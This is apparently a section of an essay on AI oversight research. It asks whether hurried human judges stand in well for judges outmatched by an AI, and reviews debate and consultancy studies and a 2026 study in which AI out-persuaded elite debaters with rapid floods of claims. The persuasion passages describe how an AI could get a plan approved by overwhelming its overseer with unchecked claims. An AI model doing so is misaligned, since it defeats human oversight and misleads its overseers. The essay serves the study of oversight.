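A hurried reader who has seen two pages out of 20 knows that 18 remain, and can lower their confidence, decline to answer or ask for more time. In Parrish and colleagues' two-turn debates, judges abstained more often and gave fewer wrong verdicts once the payments encouraged abstaining.

A judge who is less capable than the AI system may read every page and feel that the review is complete. Suppose a proof uses a theorem that holds only under a condition the proof never mentions. A mathematician who knows the theorem will look for the condition, but a reader who doesn't know it will see a complete argument with no obvious gap and have no particular reason to abstain.

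However, people often realise that they lack knowledge. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, unaided judges had a fair idea of how many exam questions they could answer, perhaps because unfamiliar legal or medical terms made their ignorance obvious. They became overconfident with an AI assistant, but the hurried readers with the same assistant did not. These differences are weak evidence because each group had only four people, but they fit Recchia and colleagues' result. Judges may be at greatest risk when a fluent explanation makes an unfamiliar subject seem clear.

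Hurried readers also make mistakes without noticing. Someone who searches a story for a keyword may find a passage that seems to answer the question. They know they skipped the rest, but may not suspect that a later scene reverses the passage's meaning. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* found that time pressure can also make people depend more on AI advice. In that respect, hurried judges may behave more like judges who are less capable than the AI than we would expect from people who know they left pages unread.

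Whether judges lack time or ability matters most for protocols in which they decide when they need help. If judges can refer doubtful cases to an expert, those who are short of time will probably refer many of the questions they would have got wrong. Judges who lack the ability may refer fewer of the questions they would get wrong, because they do not recognise them as doubtful. A test on judges who are short of time could therefore make the protocol look safer than it is.

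### Persuasion at machine speed

An AI system can also put a person under time pressure when no experimenter has set a limit. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In most of them, a participant rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a person or an AI system that argued for it.

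The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI systems still changed participants' ratings by about six points more than the debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters about eight more hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The difference shrank to 4.1 points, but the debaters' own improvement could have been due to chance.

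The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write as slowly and as briefly as a person:

| Persuader | Average words per message | Average time to reply | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 points smaller |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 points smaller |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 points smaller |
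| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Less than a second | – |

In Bostrom's terms, this looks more like an advantage in speed than in quality. The restricted AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation, while the unrestricted AI made about 37. Across groups of persuaders, the average number of claims closely predicted how far each group moved people's opinions, and it was a better predictor than the number of accurate claims.

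The median conversation in the first study lasted 14 minutes. A participant who received 37 claims in that time would have had about 23 seconds to check each one, even without writing any replies. A judge under a time limit is in a similar position. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the long, rapid messages may have given people less chance to think of objections. But they would have expected opinions formed with so little thought to fade faster, and the AI's effect did not fade faster than that of the human persuaders. Five to ten months later, 14 per cent of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5 per cent of the human persuaders' effect.

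Participants were also very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' feeling that the persuader had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. The study cannot show whether participants lacked the time to check the claims or the knowledge to doubt them. Knowledge seems to have played some part, because the AI's advantage over human persuaders was larger among people who knew relatively little about the issue (7.0 points) than among people who knew more (5.4 points).

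These participants were not acting as overseers. Most conversations were about political opinions, which have no answer key, and nobody paid them to be right. They also heard only one side, as a judge does in consultancy. The results are therefore a reason to worry about a judge who talks to a single persuasive system, but they don't show what would happen if a second system could object.

In Hackenburg and colleagues' final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser by 6.6 pence. To get a plan approved, an AI system would likewise need to persuade its overseer only until the overseer made a decision.

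### Three tests of the stand-in

Experimenters could find out how well hurried people stand in for outclassed ones by studying both with the same material. Long contracts would be suitable, because lawyers can answer questions about them with enough time, while other people may lack the necessary knowledge. The experiment would have four groups:

| | Five minutes | No time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | Time gap | No gap: these answers supply the labels |
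| People without legal training | Both gaps | Knowledge gap |

The experimenter would adjust the lawyers' five-minute limit until hurried lawyers and unhurried non-lawyers were equally accurate without help, at say 70 per cent. Any remaining differences between the groups could not then be explained just by one group finding the questions harder overall. Nobody seems to have run this experiment, but earlier studies provide some evidence on three things it could test.

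If a time limit is a good stand-in for a lack of ability, hurried lawyers and unhurried non-lawyers should choose the same wrong answers, with similar confidence. If each group gets 30 per cent of the questions wrong, one person from each group will both be wrong on about 9 per cent of the questions when their errors are unrelated, and on 30 per cent when they always fail on the same questions. Some questions are hard for everyone, which makes some overlap inevitable, so the experimenter should also measure how often two hurried lawyers fail on the same question.

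The evidence is mixed. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, solutions that fooled a small AI model also tended to fool people given 45 seconds, although that result came from a flawed pilot study. This suggests that weak judges and hurried ones can make some of the same mistakes. But QuALITY's hurried readers and Parrish and colleagues' workers tended to choose different wrong options. If even two time limits produce different errors, there is little reason to assume that either predicts the errors of people who lack knowledge.

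A researcher choosing between debate, consultancy and an AI assistant needs to know which works best, but may not need to know exactly how well each works. A time limit could therefore be good enough if the protocols rank in the same order with hurried judges as with judges less capable than the AI, even if the two groups make different mistakes. The experiment should include several protocols, because with only two, the rankings would agree by chance half the time. With four, there are 24 possible rankings, so they would agree by chance only 1 time in 24.

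A helpful AI assistant improved people's accuracy under both kinds of gap in Bowman and colleagues' experiment. Opposing arguments did not clearly help hurried readers in the two timed debate studies, but Carro and colleagues found that debates made non-experts considerably more accurate on scientific topics.

Recchia and colleagues' first study falls between these results. It had 192 participants, who discussed specialist questions with GPT-3.5 for a median of about seven minutes each. Those who first read arguments for both options were right 73 per cent of the time, and the others 69 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. When GPT-3.5's own answer was wrong, though, participants who had read both arguments did clearly better. This comparison was not part of the planned analysis, so it needs repeating. Arguments may therefore be more useful to people who lack knowledge than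 to people who lack time, perhaps because reading them uses up a hurried judge's time. But the studies also used different questions, judges and debaters, which could explain the different results.

A company that wants to rely on a protocol needs to know how many errors will remain, so the protocol should close a similar share of the time gap and the ability gap. Bowman and colleagues' experiment was too small to show whether their assistant did this.

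In Recchia and colleagues' second study, GPT-4's answers barely helped people who could already search the web. This result is not directly comparable to the large gain for hurried readers in 2022, because those readers had no similar source of help besides the assistant. It does show that how much an assistant helps depends heavily on what judges can do without it, which a time limit changes.

A time limit could pass all of these tests and still be a poor stand-in for the gap between human experts and a system that outperforms them, because the lawyers' answers supply the labels. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggests a way to go a little further, using completed research projects whose results appeared after an AI model's training ended. The model would predict the results, and experts who had not seen them could take as long as they liked to judge its predictions. The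 published results would then show where the experts had been wrong.

<!-- Editor's note, not for print: the GPQA results in the brief are left out. The research tool refused the GPQA paper as "not to be used", and the only figures supplied came second-hand after that refusal. If the bar does not cover the findings, they belong under "Twenty minutes of research". -->
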